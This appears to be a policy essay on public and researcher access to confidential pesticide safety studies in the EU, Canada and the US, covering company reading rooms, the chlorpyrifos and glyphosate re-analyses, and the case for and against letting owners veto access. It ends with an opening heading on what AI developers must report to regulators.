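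The risk that rivals will free-ride is a weaker defence of keeping full studies confidential. To register a chemical, a company generally needs to possess the full report legitimately or have permission to refer to it. For 12 years after a company submits a study summary, other registrants normally have to share the cost of the study if they want to use it. A rival therefore couldn't simply download a published report and use it in its own European registration, though it might still be able to use it elsewhere.

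### Who is the originator?

The EU's Regulation 2025/2455 extends study notification to more chemicals and will bring most of the chemicals data held by EU agencies and the Commission together on one platform. The European Chemicals Agency must launch the platform by 2 January 2029 and add other relevant older data by 2036. Article 19 gives national and EU authorities access to everything on the platform, including confidential data. The public can see everything except data that were not public under the law for which the company originally submitted them.

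Under Article 20(3), authorities may not publish those data "without the consent of the originator". Article 2(7) defines the originator as the Commission, or the EU agency or national authority, responsible for assessing confidentiality, so this does not give the company that produced the study a veto. EFSA, for instance, must ask ECHA before publishing a masked passage from a REACH file. Other parts of the regulation fit this reading. For example, Article 8(4) refers to confidentiality assessments "completed by the originator", and companies don't assess their own claims.

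Article 20 doesn't require the company's consent, but the company still has influence because it usually made the confidentiality claim and may have a right to object under the original law.

The industry had asked for something similar. In its response to a Commission consultation on access to chemicals data, Cefic wanted matters concerning another agency's data to be referred to the authority that first accepted the confidentiality claim. Referral makes some sense, since ECHA knows why it accepted a claim and EFSA may not. Without it, a company could win confidentiality from one agency and lose it at another that had never heard its reasons. Cefic also supported early public access to information on the effects of chemicals, as long as companies kept their legitimate rights over commercially valuable information.

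Under the preamble, an exception allowing disclosure applies only to data submitted under the law that contains it, which is a drawback when one agency discovers a danger in another's data. EFSA must publish confidential information that forms part of its conclusions about foreseeable harm, but it can't use that rule to publish a study from a REACH file. Under REACH, ECHA may publish confidential information when urgent action is essential, but it doesn't have to. If a chemical in food packaging causes damage over decades, EFSA could have good reasons to publish the evidence while ECHA has no emergency to justify disclosure.

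The public part of the platform will also leave out some data that aren't commercially sensitive. The preamble gives as a reason that nobody may have checked whether data are confidential if the original law didn't make them public. Anyone can still request these data under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission or agency that supplied the data handles the request, so the toxicologist may again be able to rely on the emissions rule.

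The platform will let officials assessing a pesticide see data that companies submitted under other chemicals laws, removing one of the barriers that kept the brain studies from regulators. Article 20(2) generally stops authorities from using one company's data to meet another company's legal obligations, which protects the data's owner from free-riding. But it lets them use the data to check whether a company's submission is complete.

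The platform still can't supply a full report that no authority has received. But ECHA will be able to commission its own studies under Article 24 if it can't get the results through existing law, and the Commission can ask ECHA to verify disputed evidence. ECHA must publish the results on the platform. The manufacturer must provide a free sample and can ask ECHA to keep some details of the sample's composition confidential, but has no right to withhold the results.

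## Access on the owner's own terms: company portals and reading rooms

Pesticide companies also release some studies voluntarily, on their own websites or in supervised reading rooms. This can save a toxicologist months on a formal request for an old study that EFSA hasn't published. But the company sets the terms and can generally withdraw access.

### What BASF offers

BASF publishes the study summaries it submitted to the EU for approved substances that it sells there. The full reports aren't online. To get one, a toxicologist finds its document number in the summary and fills in a form with her name, organisation, phone number and addresses. If nobody has asked for that report before, she may wait several weeks while staff black out the confidential passages, the personal details and the text of the laboratory's GLP certificate by hand. BASF then sends her a download link that works for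 seven days.

Each request covers one report, so if a weedkiller's cancer assessment rests on six rodent studies, seeing them all takes six requests. BASF also leaves out data that don't concern safety, such as how well the product works. It excludes any report in which another company has rights, unless that company agrees.

A reader may not copy the report or give it to anyone else, so a statistician who wants to help her presumably has to request his own copy. The terms also forbid her to "reprocess" the data. Judging by the surrounding text, this ban is probably aimed at reproducing the report in another format, but read literally, it could stop her from typing a tumour table into a spreadsheet.

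Scientists may quote extracts as evidence in a scientific study if they credit BASF. Like the brief excerpts that EPA allows, these extracts probably can't include the results for every animal, so anyone who doubted a scientist's calculations would have to ask BASF for the report and accept the same terms. The licence gives journalists no right to quote.

BASF bans commercial use of its study reports and counts regulatory use as commercial. The ban is presumably aimed at rivals that want to register copies of its chemicals, but the wording could also cover a toxicologist who sends EFSA a critique of a study during a public consultation. She would need to have obtained the full report before the EU review began, because BASF doesn't release full reports during a review. These restrictions matter less for newer applications, because EFSA publishes those studies itself.

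BASF can revoke her licence at any time without giving a reason. She must then return the report, return or delete all copies and associated material, and prove that she has done so. BASF may never have revoked a licence, but if it revoked hers after she published a critical paper, she could no longer check her figures against the report when somebody disputed them.

### The industry's commitment of March 2018

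BASF's offer is part of a commitment that CropLife International, the pesticide makers' global association, and its members launched on 26 March 2018, according to the association's European counterpart, ECPA (2018). BASF calls the commitment "voluntary and non-binding". In *Our Industry's Commitment To Data Transparency*, BASF explains that each company gives access for non-commercial purposes under its own protocols. Members can therefore differ in how much they release and what they let readers do with it.

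Bayer had announced its own initiative that January, and its *More Transparency in Crop Protection* claims that Bayer was the first company in the industry to make its studies public in this way. *Transparency for public trust?*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that follows lobbying in Brussels, quotes Bayer's terms of use. These are slightly more generous than BASF's about publication, because they let a user reproduce and distribute "reasonable parts" of a study in an independent scientific work. Like BASF, Bayer forbids regulatory and commercial use. It defines commercial use broadly enough to include anything that could reasonably be understood to support "the creation of profit", which might worry a consultant or someone writing a popular book.

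Corporate Europe Observatory suspects that Bayer wanted to show that the EU didn't need the transparency law the European Commission was about to propose. The timing fits but doesn't prove the motive. The industry still wanted to keep control over testing. Three months after the commitment, ECPA argued that companies should continue to commission their own studies.

The companies' terms may not be fully enforceable in Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory tentatively reads the EU's 2019 copyright directive as giving research organisations a right to copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer, even if a contract forbids it. A university toxicologist might therefore be able to extract the tables from a BASF report even if the licence prohibits reprocessing. An independent researcher has weaker protection, because the owner can opt out of allowing such copying.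 Neither gains a right to publish the tables.

### Seventy-one glyphosate studies in a Brussels room

In early 2016 EFSA refused a request for three cancer studies of glyphosate because the companies that owned them had not given permission. The requester asked EFSA to reconsider. *BTO, Discussion re access to glyphosate information* (2016), an internal European Commission record, describes a conference call on 17 March in which EFSA, the Commission and the industry discussed how to respond. EFSA could send sanitised copies to the requester, publish the studies or, if the companies agreed, provide a reading room.

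The industry strongly objected to the first two options because it feared "misuse of the raw data". Requesters often posted online the documents they received, even when EFSA's covering letter carried a disclaimer. The industry was willing to consider a reading room. EFSA suggested making it virtual, so that anyone could read the studies online without travelling to the agency's offices in Parma, but couldn't copy and paste the text.

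One Commission official had told colleagues before the call that a reading room would at least improve on the status quo. But campaigners wanted to re-analyse the data electronically, and the official wrote that "a reading room or even a PDF document are not sufficient" for that.

On 4 April the EU's health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, asked the Glyphosate Task Force, the group of companies seeking to renew the weedkiller's approval, to publish the full studies. The group replied the same day, promising to set up reading rooms voluntarily and as an exception. In *Glyphosate — arrangement with the Glyphosate Task Force?*, Häusling (2016), a Green member of the European Parliament, asked whether the Commission and the companies had colluded. The Commission's emails show that the industry already knew a letter was coming and had been considering a reading room since at least mid-March,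 which could explain the quick reply without collusion.

The Glyphosate Task Force opened its reading room in Brussels that August. The room contained 71 toxicology studies owned by the group's members, including Monsanto and Syngenta. The group said it had redacted very little. Anyone who registered and accepted the conditions could enter until the end of October.

GMWatch's *Glyphosate Task Force opens reading room for secret industry studies* (2016) quotes the conditions for visiting the room. A security guard escorted each visitor there, and two guards watched over it. Visitors had to hand in their phones, laptops, cameras and USB sticks. The task force could tell its member companies who had come. Greens/EFA's *Fake transparency*, written for a protest outside the room that September, adds that visitors could not make digital copies or search the documents, and that people in such rooms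 generally keep only a pen and paper.

Independent scientists could do some re-analysis of the data, so GMWatch, a campaign site, slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that they could not. A simple trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, needs only the number of rats and the number with tumours in each group. For a study with four groups, that is eight numbers, which anyone can write down. But a summary often contains those numbers already, and EFSA had published detailed summaries of the studies.

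The full report also shows when each rat died and what the pathologist found in it. A rat that dies early has less time to develop a tumour, so if the weedkiller shortens the lives of the high-dose rats, the simple test may miss a cancer effect. The statistician then has to adjust for each animal's survival. Copying ten facts about each of 400 rats means writing and checking 4,000 entries by hand for one study. A determined visitor might manage this for one or two of the 71 studies.

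The reading room opened before the EU made its final decision on glyphosate. EFSA had finished its assessment, but the EU had extended the approval by 18 months while ECHA examined whether glyphosate causes cancer. A visitor could therefore have published an analysis in time to influence the decision. After the room closed, though, nobody could have gone back to check the visitor's notes against the studies.

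### Canada's reading room

Canada's reading room for pesticide studies is much like the one in Brussels, but the government runs it and the law requires it. Section 43 of Canada's *Pest Control Products Act* (2002) requires the health minister to let a person inspect confidential test data unless the minister has reason to think the person would use them, or help someone else use them, to register a pesticide. Applicants swear an affidavit about their purpose. A false statement can bring a fine of up to 500,000 Canadian dollars or three years in prison.

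According to Health Canada's *Inspection of Confidential Test Data Supporting Pesticide Registration Decisions*, the department tells the company which organisation a reader belongs to, but not who the reader is, and the company can't object. Inspection is free and takes place in Ottawa, where readers leave their devices at reception and read the studies on a computer with disabled ports and no internet connection. They may take notes if they agree to let officials photocopy the notes and keep the copies on file.

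Canada's National Observer describes a reader, McCumsey, who flew to Ottawa to see data on the insecticide chlorpyrifos and could consult them only during business hours. Since the pandemic, Health Canada has also sent studies by courier on an encrypted USB key. This saves readers the trip, but the software stops them from copying or printing anything, so a statistician still has to transcribe the numbers. Officials switch off the key remotely on its expiry date.

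Readers can inspect the studies on a new pesticide only after Canada has registered it. They then have 60 days from a major decision to file a scientific objection, and Health Canada won't extend the deadline if their inspection comes late. For an existing pesticide whose review began in 2022 or later, readers can inspect the studies when Health Canada proposes a decision, before it makes a final one.

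The right to inspect ends when the product is no longer registered. If Health Canada immediately cancels a pesticide it finds too dangerous, the agency doesn't make the supporting studies available under this procedure. Scientists studying similar chemicals may therefore be unable to read the evidence behind a ban.

In 2024 the Canadian government proposed to let readers have copies. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Pest Control Products Regulations* (2024) acknowledged that the existing arrangements make it much harder for academics and campaign groups to re-analyse the evidence. Under the proposal, residents of Canada could have kept a study for up to five years for research or re-analysis, without an affidavit. They would have had to store it securely in Canada, publish none of the data and destroy their copies when they finished, but they could have kept and published their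 own conclusions. The study's owner would still have had a right to payment from rivals, because the rules would not have counted this disclosure as publication.

A statistician could have done a proper analysis under these rules, but only other residents of Canada could have obtained the data to check it. The proposal would also have let the minister refuse requests because of their scope, volume or repetitiveness, which might have caused trouble for a researcher comparing dozens of studies. The National Farmers Union noted that section 43, by contrast, gives access to any person and lets the minister deny it only to prevent use of the data for registration.

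The Ontario Federation of Agriculture objected because it thought the existing right to inspect gave enough access and feared that people would misinterpret the data or use them selectively. Other commenters thought the amendments unnecessary, too expensive or too weak. In its regulatory plan for 2025 to 2028, Health Canada says that it has completed its review and is "pivoting" to cheaper policy and procedural options, but it doesn't say whether readers will get copies. Parliament amended the Act again in June 2026, but section 43 still gives no right to a copy. The changes that Mondaq's *Bill C-30 Amendments To The Pest Control Products Act* (2026) describes concern food security, economic security and emergency use.

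### Panels that decide on drug trial data

Some drug companies have given outsiders much of the decision about who can use their trial data. In 2013 GlaxoSmithKline opened a website where researchers could request patient-level data from its trials, and other companies joined what became Clinical Study Data Request. A researcher submits a question and an analysis plan. An independent panel judges whether the proposal makes scientific sense and whether the team can carry it out. If the panel approves, the researcher signs an agreement and normally works on the data inside a secure system. There she can analyze the patients' records and take out her results, but she can't download the records.

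Sponsors choose which trials to list, and under Clinical Study Data Request they have kept the right to decline requests that create a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. Johnson & Johnson gave up more control in its agreement with the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which gives Yale the final say on requests.

A statistician using a secure system avoids the transcription problem that made the Brussels room nearly useless for statistical work. Other researchers can apply for the same data and rerun her analysis. But companies usually list a trial only after regulators have decided on the drug, so she generally can't publish in time to affect the approval.

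| Arrangement | Can a statistician re-analyse the study? | Can she publish before the decision? | Can others check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASF's full reports | Probably, depending on what "reprocess" means | Only if she got the report before the EU review began | Yes, if BASF gives them the report too |
| Brussels room, 2016 | Only with what she could copy by hand | Yes | Only while the room was open |
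| Canada's reading room | Only with what she can copy by hand | For recent reviews of existing pesticides, but not for new ones | Yes, while the product is registered |
| Canada's abandoned proposal | Yes | The same as in the reading room | Yes, if they live in Canada |
| Drug trial panels | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the panel and sponsor allow it |

### Which conditions the owners' reasons support

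BASF's main reason for restricting access is competition. It says that pesticide makers invest about $3 billion a year in innovation, and that disclosing commercial secrets would discourage this. The argument supports blacking out manufacturing details and forbidding readers to use the report to register a product. It also gives some support to a ban on putting whole reports online, because they could be misused abroad.

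It doesn't explain why a toxicologist can't share the report with her statistician, who could accept the same conditions, or why she has to ask for reports one at a time. It also doesn't justify treating a critique sent to EFSA as commercial use. BASF could easily fix that by instead banning use of the report to obtain or support a registration, which is close to what Canadian law does.

BASF also wants to protect researchers' privacy and safety. Animal testing attracts threats, so a company has good reason to remove the names and home addresses of laboratory staff. The remaining tables then contain only data on rats, which raise no medical privacy concerns. Drug companies have a much better case for keeping data inside a secure system, since someone might recognise a patient from an age, a rare disease and a date of death. BASF's redactions may also hide too much. If they cover the laboratory's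 name, readers can't tell whether it had problems with other studies.

The fear of misuse is harder to assess because it is unclear from the Commission's record of the 2016 call what the industry meant. If the industry meant copying by competitors, the conditions on registration already deal with most of the problem. If it meant bad statistics, a company could ask readers to submit an analysis plan, as the drug panels do, or it could publish a reply. Stopping readers from sharing the data makes a mistaken analysis harder to correct, because other scientists can't use the data to find the error.

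BASF gives no separate reason in its FAQ for refusing to release reports during an EU review. When the industry lobbied against early publication by EFSA in 2018, it argued that other sectors, such as pharmaceuticals, released data later. The drug trial platforms do release data later, but that doesn't show that waiting is a good idea. The European Parliament rejected a delay by 332 votes to 312, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

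None of these reasons supports revoking a licence without explanation. A company needs some way to deal with a reader who passes a report to a competitor. Under the Canadian proposal, the minister would have revoked access if the reader broke the rules or stopped living in Canada. BASF could make rule-breaking its ground for revoking a licence without losing any protection against rivals.

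## What outside readers have found, and the case for and against an owner's say

In two well-known disputes, scientists outside government and industry obtained pesticide companies' safety data, reanalysed them and disagreed with the companies' conclusions. The EU took the work on the insecticide chlorpyrifos into account when it ended that chemical's approval, but the work on the weedkiller glyphosate did not persuade the European agencies. Companies that want a say in who reads their studies often argue from predictions about what outsiders will do with them, and these cases are a way to check those predictions.

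### A rat study of chlorpyrifos, reread after twenty years

Chlorpyrifos kills insects by blocking an enzyme that nerves need to stop a signal. It does the same to people at high doses, so regulators have usually based its safety limits on the dose at which it starts to affect the enzyme in the blood. If the chemical can also harm a growing brain in some other way at lower doses, those limits are too loose.

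In 1998 a contract laboratory finished a developmental neurotoxicity study of chlorpyrifos for the manufacturer, Dow. Technicians gave pregnant rats 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day from the sixth day of pregnancy until the pups were 11 days old. The laboratory reported no effect on the pups' brains or behaviour at the two lower doses. At the highest dose the pups had lighter brains, but their mothers were ill and eating less, and the laboratory concluded that the pups were undernourished.

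Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, started from a summary of results that a journal published in 2000. In that summary, the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, looked slightly short in female pups at every dose. To find out why, they used freedom of information law to get the full study report, which contains the measurements behind the averages.

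They compared the height of the pups' cerebellums with the weight of their brains. Undernourishment should shrink the whole brain roughly evenly and not change this ratio much, whereas damage to the cerebellum would lower it. The laboratory had instead averaged the change across all the brain regions it measured, which can hide damage to a single region. EPA reviewers noticed this in 2000 and called it an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data", but apparently they never made the company correct it.

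| Daily dose (mg/kg) | The laboratory's conclusion | Cerebellum height in 11-day-old pups, on re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 1 | No effect | 8–11% lower than in untreated pups, relative to brain weight, in both sexes |
| 5 | Smaller brains because of undernourishment | 9–14% lower in absolute terms, with a similar fall in brain weight |

Each group had only six pups of each sex, but the differences at the two lower doses were so large and consistent that they were unlikely to be due to chance. The report also gave reasons to doubt the laboratory's other reassuring results. A laboratory has to show that its tests can detect a chemical known to harm the developing brain, and this one used lead. Its behavioural tests found nothing wrong with the lead-exposed pups, so finding nothing wrong at the lower doses of chlorpyrifos is weak evidence that those doses are safe.

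Scientists from Dow, its successor Corteva and the laboratory company Charles River replied within months in *Letter to the editor regarding “safety of safety evaluation of pesticides”* (Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues, 2019). They argued that the cerebellums were smaller because of when the laboratory prepared the brains. It prepared the low-dose and middle-dose brains 39 days after those of the untreated and high-dose pups, and brain tissue keeps shrinking in preservative. If that is right, the untreated pups are a poor comparison for the two lower doses and the 8–11% difference means little.

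Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2019), in *Response to Juberg et al*, replied that the delay contradicted the study's own description of its methods. They also pointed out that preservative isn't known to shrink the cerebellum alone, yet no other brain region was smaller in the young pups at the two lower doses. In older females from the middle-dose group, whose brains were documented as having spent longer in preservative, the cerebellum hadn't shrunk.

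The researchers have the stronger argument, because a general shrinking of tissue should have shown up in more than one place. But the full report wasn't enough to settle the disagreement. The laboratory's dated entries for each brain would probably show whether there was a 39-day gap, but neither letter reproduces them. Under GLP, those entries belong in an archive that government inspectors can open but academics can't.

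### What the finding changed in Europe

The EU was deciding whether to renew chlorpyrifos's approval when the re-analysis came out. Spain, which led the assessment, had proposed treating 1 milligram as harmless to the pups. Experts from the member states and EFSA met in April 2019. According to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019), they gave "particular attention" to the re-analysis, and all but one agreed that even 0.3 milligrams had done harm. They knew about the problem with the lead test and other weaknesses in the study, but most thought the effects on the pups still mattered.

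This changed how Europe read the study, though the re-analysis probably didn't decide the outcome. Some tests suggested that chlorpyrifos might damage DNA. Spain proposed that the companies run a new test to settle the question, but they didn't do so during the renewal procedure. EFSA concluded that the unresolved question about DNA prevented it from setting any safe dose, whatever the rat study showed. The Commission refused to renew the approval in January 2020, and the preamble to its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/18* (2020) also puts DNA damage first, followed by the rat study and research on children. The EU ended the approval of a close relative, chlorpyrifos-methyl, at the same time, and in October 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union announced that the General Court had dismissed two companies' challenge to that decision.

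EPA's reviewers had doubted the study before the outsiders did. In 2000 they found that grown female offspring at 1 milligram had a smaller parietal cortex, another brain region. They couldn't identify a harmless dose because the laboratory hadn't supplied those measurements for the lowest dose. Nearly two decades later, the Spanish assessors had the same study and still proposed 1 milligram as the harmless dose. At most, the re-analysis made European officials look again at a study that American officials had already found inadequate.

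### Thirty-seven tumour findings for glyphosate

The industry itself had published much of the tumour data on glyphosate. In *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015) reviewed tumour counts from 14 long-term studies of rats and mice and found little reason for concern. Saltmiras worked for Monsanto. A month after the paper appeared, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year, EFSA concluded the opposite.

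Christopher Portier, an American statistician who had advised the cancer agency's panel and later testified for people suing Monsanto, analysed the data that EFSA had released to members of the European Parliament. In May 2017 he wrote to the president of the European Commission that he had found eight significant increases in tumours that neither EFSA nor ECHA had included in its assessment. Portier (2020), in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, identified 21 long-term rodent studies, judged 13 of them good and detailed enough to re-analyse, and reported 37 significant tumour findings.

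A finding is "significant" here if chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong less than one time in 20. Whether a result is significant can depend on the choice of test, so honest people can disagree about the same data. Suppose a laboratory gives four groups of 50 male mice 0, 157, 814 or 4,841 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram per day, and kidney tumours appear in 1, 0, 1 and 3 mice respectively. The usual approximate version of the trend test gives a probability of about 0.03, which is significant, but an exact version gives 0.06, which isn't. Comparing only the top dose with the untreated mice gives 0.31.

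The European agencies didn't think findings of this kind amounted to evidence of cancer. One of their objections was multiple testing. A pathologist looks for many kinds of tumour in both sexes, and the more comparisons a statistician makes, the more will look significant by chance. With 20 tumour types, two sexes and 13 studies, there would be 520 comparisons, and about 26 could look significant by chance, which makes the 37 significant findings much less alarming. The true number of chance findings would be lower, because a tumour that appears in only one or two animals can hardly ever reach significance. Portier also pooled results from different studies, which is a sensible response to the objection because chance is a poor explanation for a tumour that keeps recurring in the same kind of mouse.

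The agencies also compared the tumour rates with historical controls, untreated animals from earlier studies. If 6% of the top-dose mice have a tumour and untreated groups have sometimes reached 6%, the result may be ordinary variation. The comparison is useful for rare tumours but easy to misuse. Laboratories, diets and strains of mice differ between studies, and a large enough collection of old studies will include a group with a high rate of almost any tumour. Portier used historical controls too, so the dispute is partly about which old studies are a fair comparison.

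Their other objection was that some tumours appeared only at very high doses. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a review of the EU assessment, lists top doses of 4,116 and 4,841 milligrams in two of the mouse studies, while test guidelines generally treat 1,000 as high enough. At the next dose down, roughly 800 milligrams, male mice in one study already weighed less than they should have, and mice in the other had digestive problems. An animal that is generally unwell may develop tumours for reasons that don't apply to people who eat traces of glyphosate in food. This is a strong objection to counting tumours found only at the top dose in those two studies, but it doesn't apply to tumours found at lower doses.

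The EU renewed glyphosate's approval in 2017 and again in 2023, so Portier's analysis did not change the decision. He worked from the companies' own tumour counts, so his analysis isn't evidence that they hid tumours. Releasing the files let a third statistician check both sides, and the argument moved from what the files contained to how to interpret them.

Neither case shows how often company studies are wrong. Mie and his colleagues picked a study whose published summary looked odd, and they caution that their findings may not generalise. Portier picked a highly controversial weedkiller. A scientist whose re-analysis agrees with the original study will also have trouble getting it published. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to draw perhaps a hundred study reports at random, fix the method of analysis in advance, and publish the results whatever they showed.

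### Trade secrets

Some study reports contain trade secrets, but neither re-analysis needed any. The chlorpyrifos researchers used the sizes and weights of rat brains. Portier used tumour counts, which are hard to claim as a commercial secret because a Monsanto scientist has helped to publish such counts from 14 studies.

Lutter and colleagues, whose proposal grew out of a meeting the pesticide industry paid for, saw no conflict here. They accepted that EPA should black out manufacturing processes and the other items American law protects, because this information is "generally not related to assessing risks". They wanted everything else a re-analysis would need, including the protocol and the computer programs.

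The trade secret argument therefore supports redaction, but the word "generally" in that quotation matters, because an impurity or an inert ingredient can be both a trade secret and toxic. When the confidential item is part of the danger, a regulator that has to choose should favour disclosure, as EU law does when it requires EFSA to publish findings about foreseeable harm.

### Misreading and campaigns

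The companies' best example of a misreading comes from a different laboratory's 2015 test of chlorpyrifos-methyl. Mie and his colleagues obtained that report too, and found that 40 of 80 measurements of cerebellum height were missing. The laboratory had explained fewer than half of the gaps, which looks terrible to an outsider.

Juberg and colleagues explained that gaps are normal in such studies. Measurements are comparable only if the brain slices come from exactly the same place and angle in every animal, so the pathologist discards slices that don't match, without knowing which dose the animal received. They added that readers unfamiliar with this kind of study may not understand its quality controls. Their point is fair, and "missing data" was a somewhat misleading description of a deliberate exclusion.

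The laboratory's experts had corrected one impression, but a narrower criticism remained. Mie and colleagues replied that fewer than six animals of each sex at each dose is insufficient under a recent test guideline, and that three of the four groups of young pups fell short. The study report hadn't mentioned this, and a reader could discover it only from the raw data. The exchange took place in one journal in less than five months.

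Outsiders also needed the full report, not just a study summary, to follow and check some of the companies' claims. The companies said that EPA had suggested the changes to the study's statistical plan. The researchers replied that they had meant different changes, dated 9 April 1998, after the laboratory had completed its draft report. The laboratory had also used a cut-off for statistical significance of 0.02 instead of the customary 0.05, which makes a harmful effect easier to miss. The researchers denied that the paper the companies cited recommended this stricter cut-off.

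Misreading a safety study can do damage. If a campaign based on bad statistics drives a pesticide off the market, farmers may switch to something worse that nobody has studied as closely. Mie and colleagues similarly warned about replacing chlorpyrifos with less thoroughly studied relatives. Campaigners do select the most alarming numbers, and a company can reasonably resent having to explain its pathology findings to people who have already decided to campaign against its product.

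Still, withholding the report is a poor way to prevent misreading. People who can't read a study will argue about it anyway, from summaries and leaks. The company also can't be the judge of who is likely to misread it, because it has an interest in treating every critical reading as mistaken. A published reply like Dow's, or an analysis plan like the ones the drug trial panels require, would address much of the problem without denying anyone access.

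### Pressure before a decision

Companies sometimes say that assessors need to finish their work undisturbed, and that early release invites lobbying. There was plenty of pressure over glyphosate, but much of it built up while the full studies were secret, and people were angry partly because of the secrecy.

The chlorpyrifos assessment shows how early access can work. The researchers published their analysis in November 2018, Dow's side replied in mid-March 2019, and the experts met in the first week of April, so the experts had time to consider both the criticism and the defence before reaching a view. The Commission later invited the companies to comment on EFSA's statement and on its own draft report, so the companies were the last to comment before the decision. If the researchers had received the study in 2021, they could have published the same analysis, but the EU would already have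 made its decision.

Assessors also hear from the owner throughout the review. The company writes the application, answers their questions and objects to their drafts, all with access to the full data. A rule that keeps outsiders away until the decision therefore leaves officials under pressure from the company alone.

Lutter and colleagues wanted the data released before public comment began, but they would generally let academic researchers wait until they had published their articles, because academic careers depend on publishing first. A pesticide company that has filed its study with a regulator has no similar reason to wait.

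That leaves a short delay, long enough for the regulator to check that the application is complete and for the company to mark what it considers confidential. Officials may also need to keep their own unfinished drafts private so that they can change their minds without embarrassment, but that reason doesn't apply to a finished rat study.

### Whether the regulator's own reading is enough

The remaining argument is that outsiders add little because a competent regulator has already read the study. Regulators employ full-time toxicologists, can demand the raw data, and can compare the study with others that no outsider has seen. The peer reviewers who saw the full Pigment Violet 29 reports found nothing important in the redacted passages.

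Reviewers also have a great deal to read. For the renewal of chlorpyrifos in Europe, the companies submitted 100 unpublished studies of toxicology and metabolism, which Mie and colleagues thought probably came to tens of thousands of pages. A reviewer with that much material will naturally rely on the laboratory's own conclusions, while an academic with a hunch can spend months on one brain region. Mie and colleagues thought the low-dose pattern would probably have prompted further investigation in 1999 if the laboratory had reported it.

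It also isn't clear which regulator's reading is supposed to be enough. EPA and the Spanish assessors drew different conclusions from the same chlorpyrifos study, and EPA and the EU also disagreed about the ethoprophos study. An outsider with the report can ask why. The regulator's reading may well be good enough for most studies, but nobody can know this unless others read some of them, so it is an awkward reason for refusing access.

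### When a demand for open data shuts out good studies

Openness can also be used against research that a company dislikes. Companies' animal studies come with complete records because GLP requires them. But the records of many of the best studies of people can't be published, because the researchers promised their subjects privacy. A regulator that counts only studies with open data will therefore tend to keep the companies' animal studies and exclude many of the best studies of people, including children.

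Critics say that something like this happened to chlorpyrifos in the United States. Researchers at Columbia University had followed 254 children in New York City, measuring chlorpyrifos in their umbilical cord blood at birth. By age three, the more exposed children did worse on tests of movement and mental development. EPA's scientific advisers called the study "epidemiologically sound" in 2008. In 2016, EPA staff used the Columbia data to derive much lower safety limits. For children aged one to two, the limit for long-term exposure was 0.0017 micrograms per kilogram per day. The EU's acceptable daily intake at the time was 1 microgram per kilogram, almost 600 times as much.

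In 2020 EPA went back to basing its limits for chlorpyrifos on the pesticide's effect on the enzyme. EPA staff Drew, Liccione and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Chlorpyrifos Human Health Risk Assessment* that the science on brain development "remains unresolved", and calculated the risks both with and without an extra tenfold safety margin. Friedman (2020) reported in the New York Times that the agency had excluded several studies of people, most prominently Columbia's.

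The lack of raw data was a large part of the reason, according to the Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic's *Comments on Proposed Interim Registration Review Decision for Chlorpyrifos* (2021). The Harvard clinic was writing for a group of scientists including Mie, Rudén, Grandjean and some of the Columbia researchers, so it was not neutral. It noted that EPA had for decades relied on studies with confidential data, including key evidence on lead and mercury. The campaign group Beyond Pesticides (2020) says that the Columbia researchers offered to let EPA see the data privately and that the agency declined. If so, EPA wanted more than a chance to check the results.

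EPA was then working on a rule to apply this approach generally, which it proposed in 2018 and finalized in January 2021. Under the rule, the agency would have given less weight to a study of how harm rises with dose if the study was pivotal to a decision and outsiders couldn't get the data to check it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Chlorpyrifos Assessment* argues that the agency applied the principle to chlorpyrifos before the rule was final.

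The rule lasted less than a month. A federal judge in Montana found that EPA had wrongly treated it as a matter of internal procedure, and he vacated it on 1 February 2021, when a new administration was no longer defending it. The ruling was about EPA's legal authority and procedure, and it left open whether a regulator may give a study less weight because its data are private.

President Trump revived the question in May 2025 when he signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It tells federal agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, with exceptions for personal privacy and confidential business information. On its face the order concerns data that an agency already holds, so it doesn't require EPA to ignore a study like Columbia's. But it makes reproducibility a test of good science, and an official could cite that to give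 such a study less weight, while it would be harder to use against a company's redacted rat study.

In 2018, Mie and colleagues warned that a narrow focus on raw data could tilt decisions towards industry-sponsored studies. The Dow study they examined had raw data and complied with Good Laboratory Practice, but its laboratory had failed to detect the effects of lead on behaviour. Open data make a study easier to check, but they don't guarantee that it was done well.

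Lutter and colleagues proposed a better approach than excluding studies whose data weren't public. Companies, universities and government would all meet the same standard of disclosure, and where EPA couldn't get or release a study's data, it would say how much access it had and explain how it had weighed the study against the other evidence. A regulator can also have someone check private records under a promise of confidentiality. The Health Effects Institute, which the US government and the car industry fund jointly, did such a check in 2000 on two large American studies of air pollution and death rates. Its analysts worked with the original confidential data and largely confirmed the results.

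### Whether anything supports a veto

An owner veto would be justified only if reading the study did harm that no redaction, short delay or condition of use could prevent. The strongest argument for a veto is that a rival could use the report to register a copy of the product abroad. That justifies refusing rivals, as American law does, but not a university toxicologist who wants to know whether the product harmed the test animals' offspring.

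An owner that doesn't have to hand over a study, like the foreign company behind the pigment studies, can offer it on condition that it stays secret. A regulator may think, sometimes rightly, that a secret study is better than none. This gives the owner bargaining power but doesn't justify a veto, and a legal duty to submit the study removes that power.

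## What AI developers must show to governments and to the public

Unlike pesticide companies, developers of general-purpose AI models don't need approval from the EU or the United States before release, so governments have to obtain safety results by requiring reports and fining developers that don't comply. EU officials can demand the full results of a safety evaluation, but the public may not even get a summary. California requires developers to publish summaries, but its officials also get little more than summaries. Illinois will add an outside auditor in 2028.

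### Full results for the EU's AI Office

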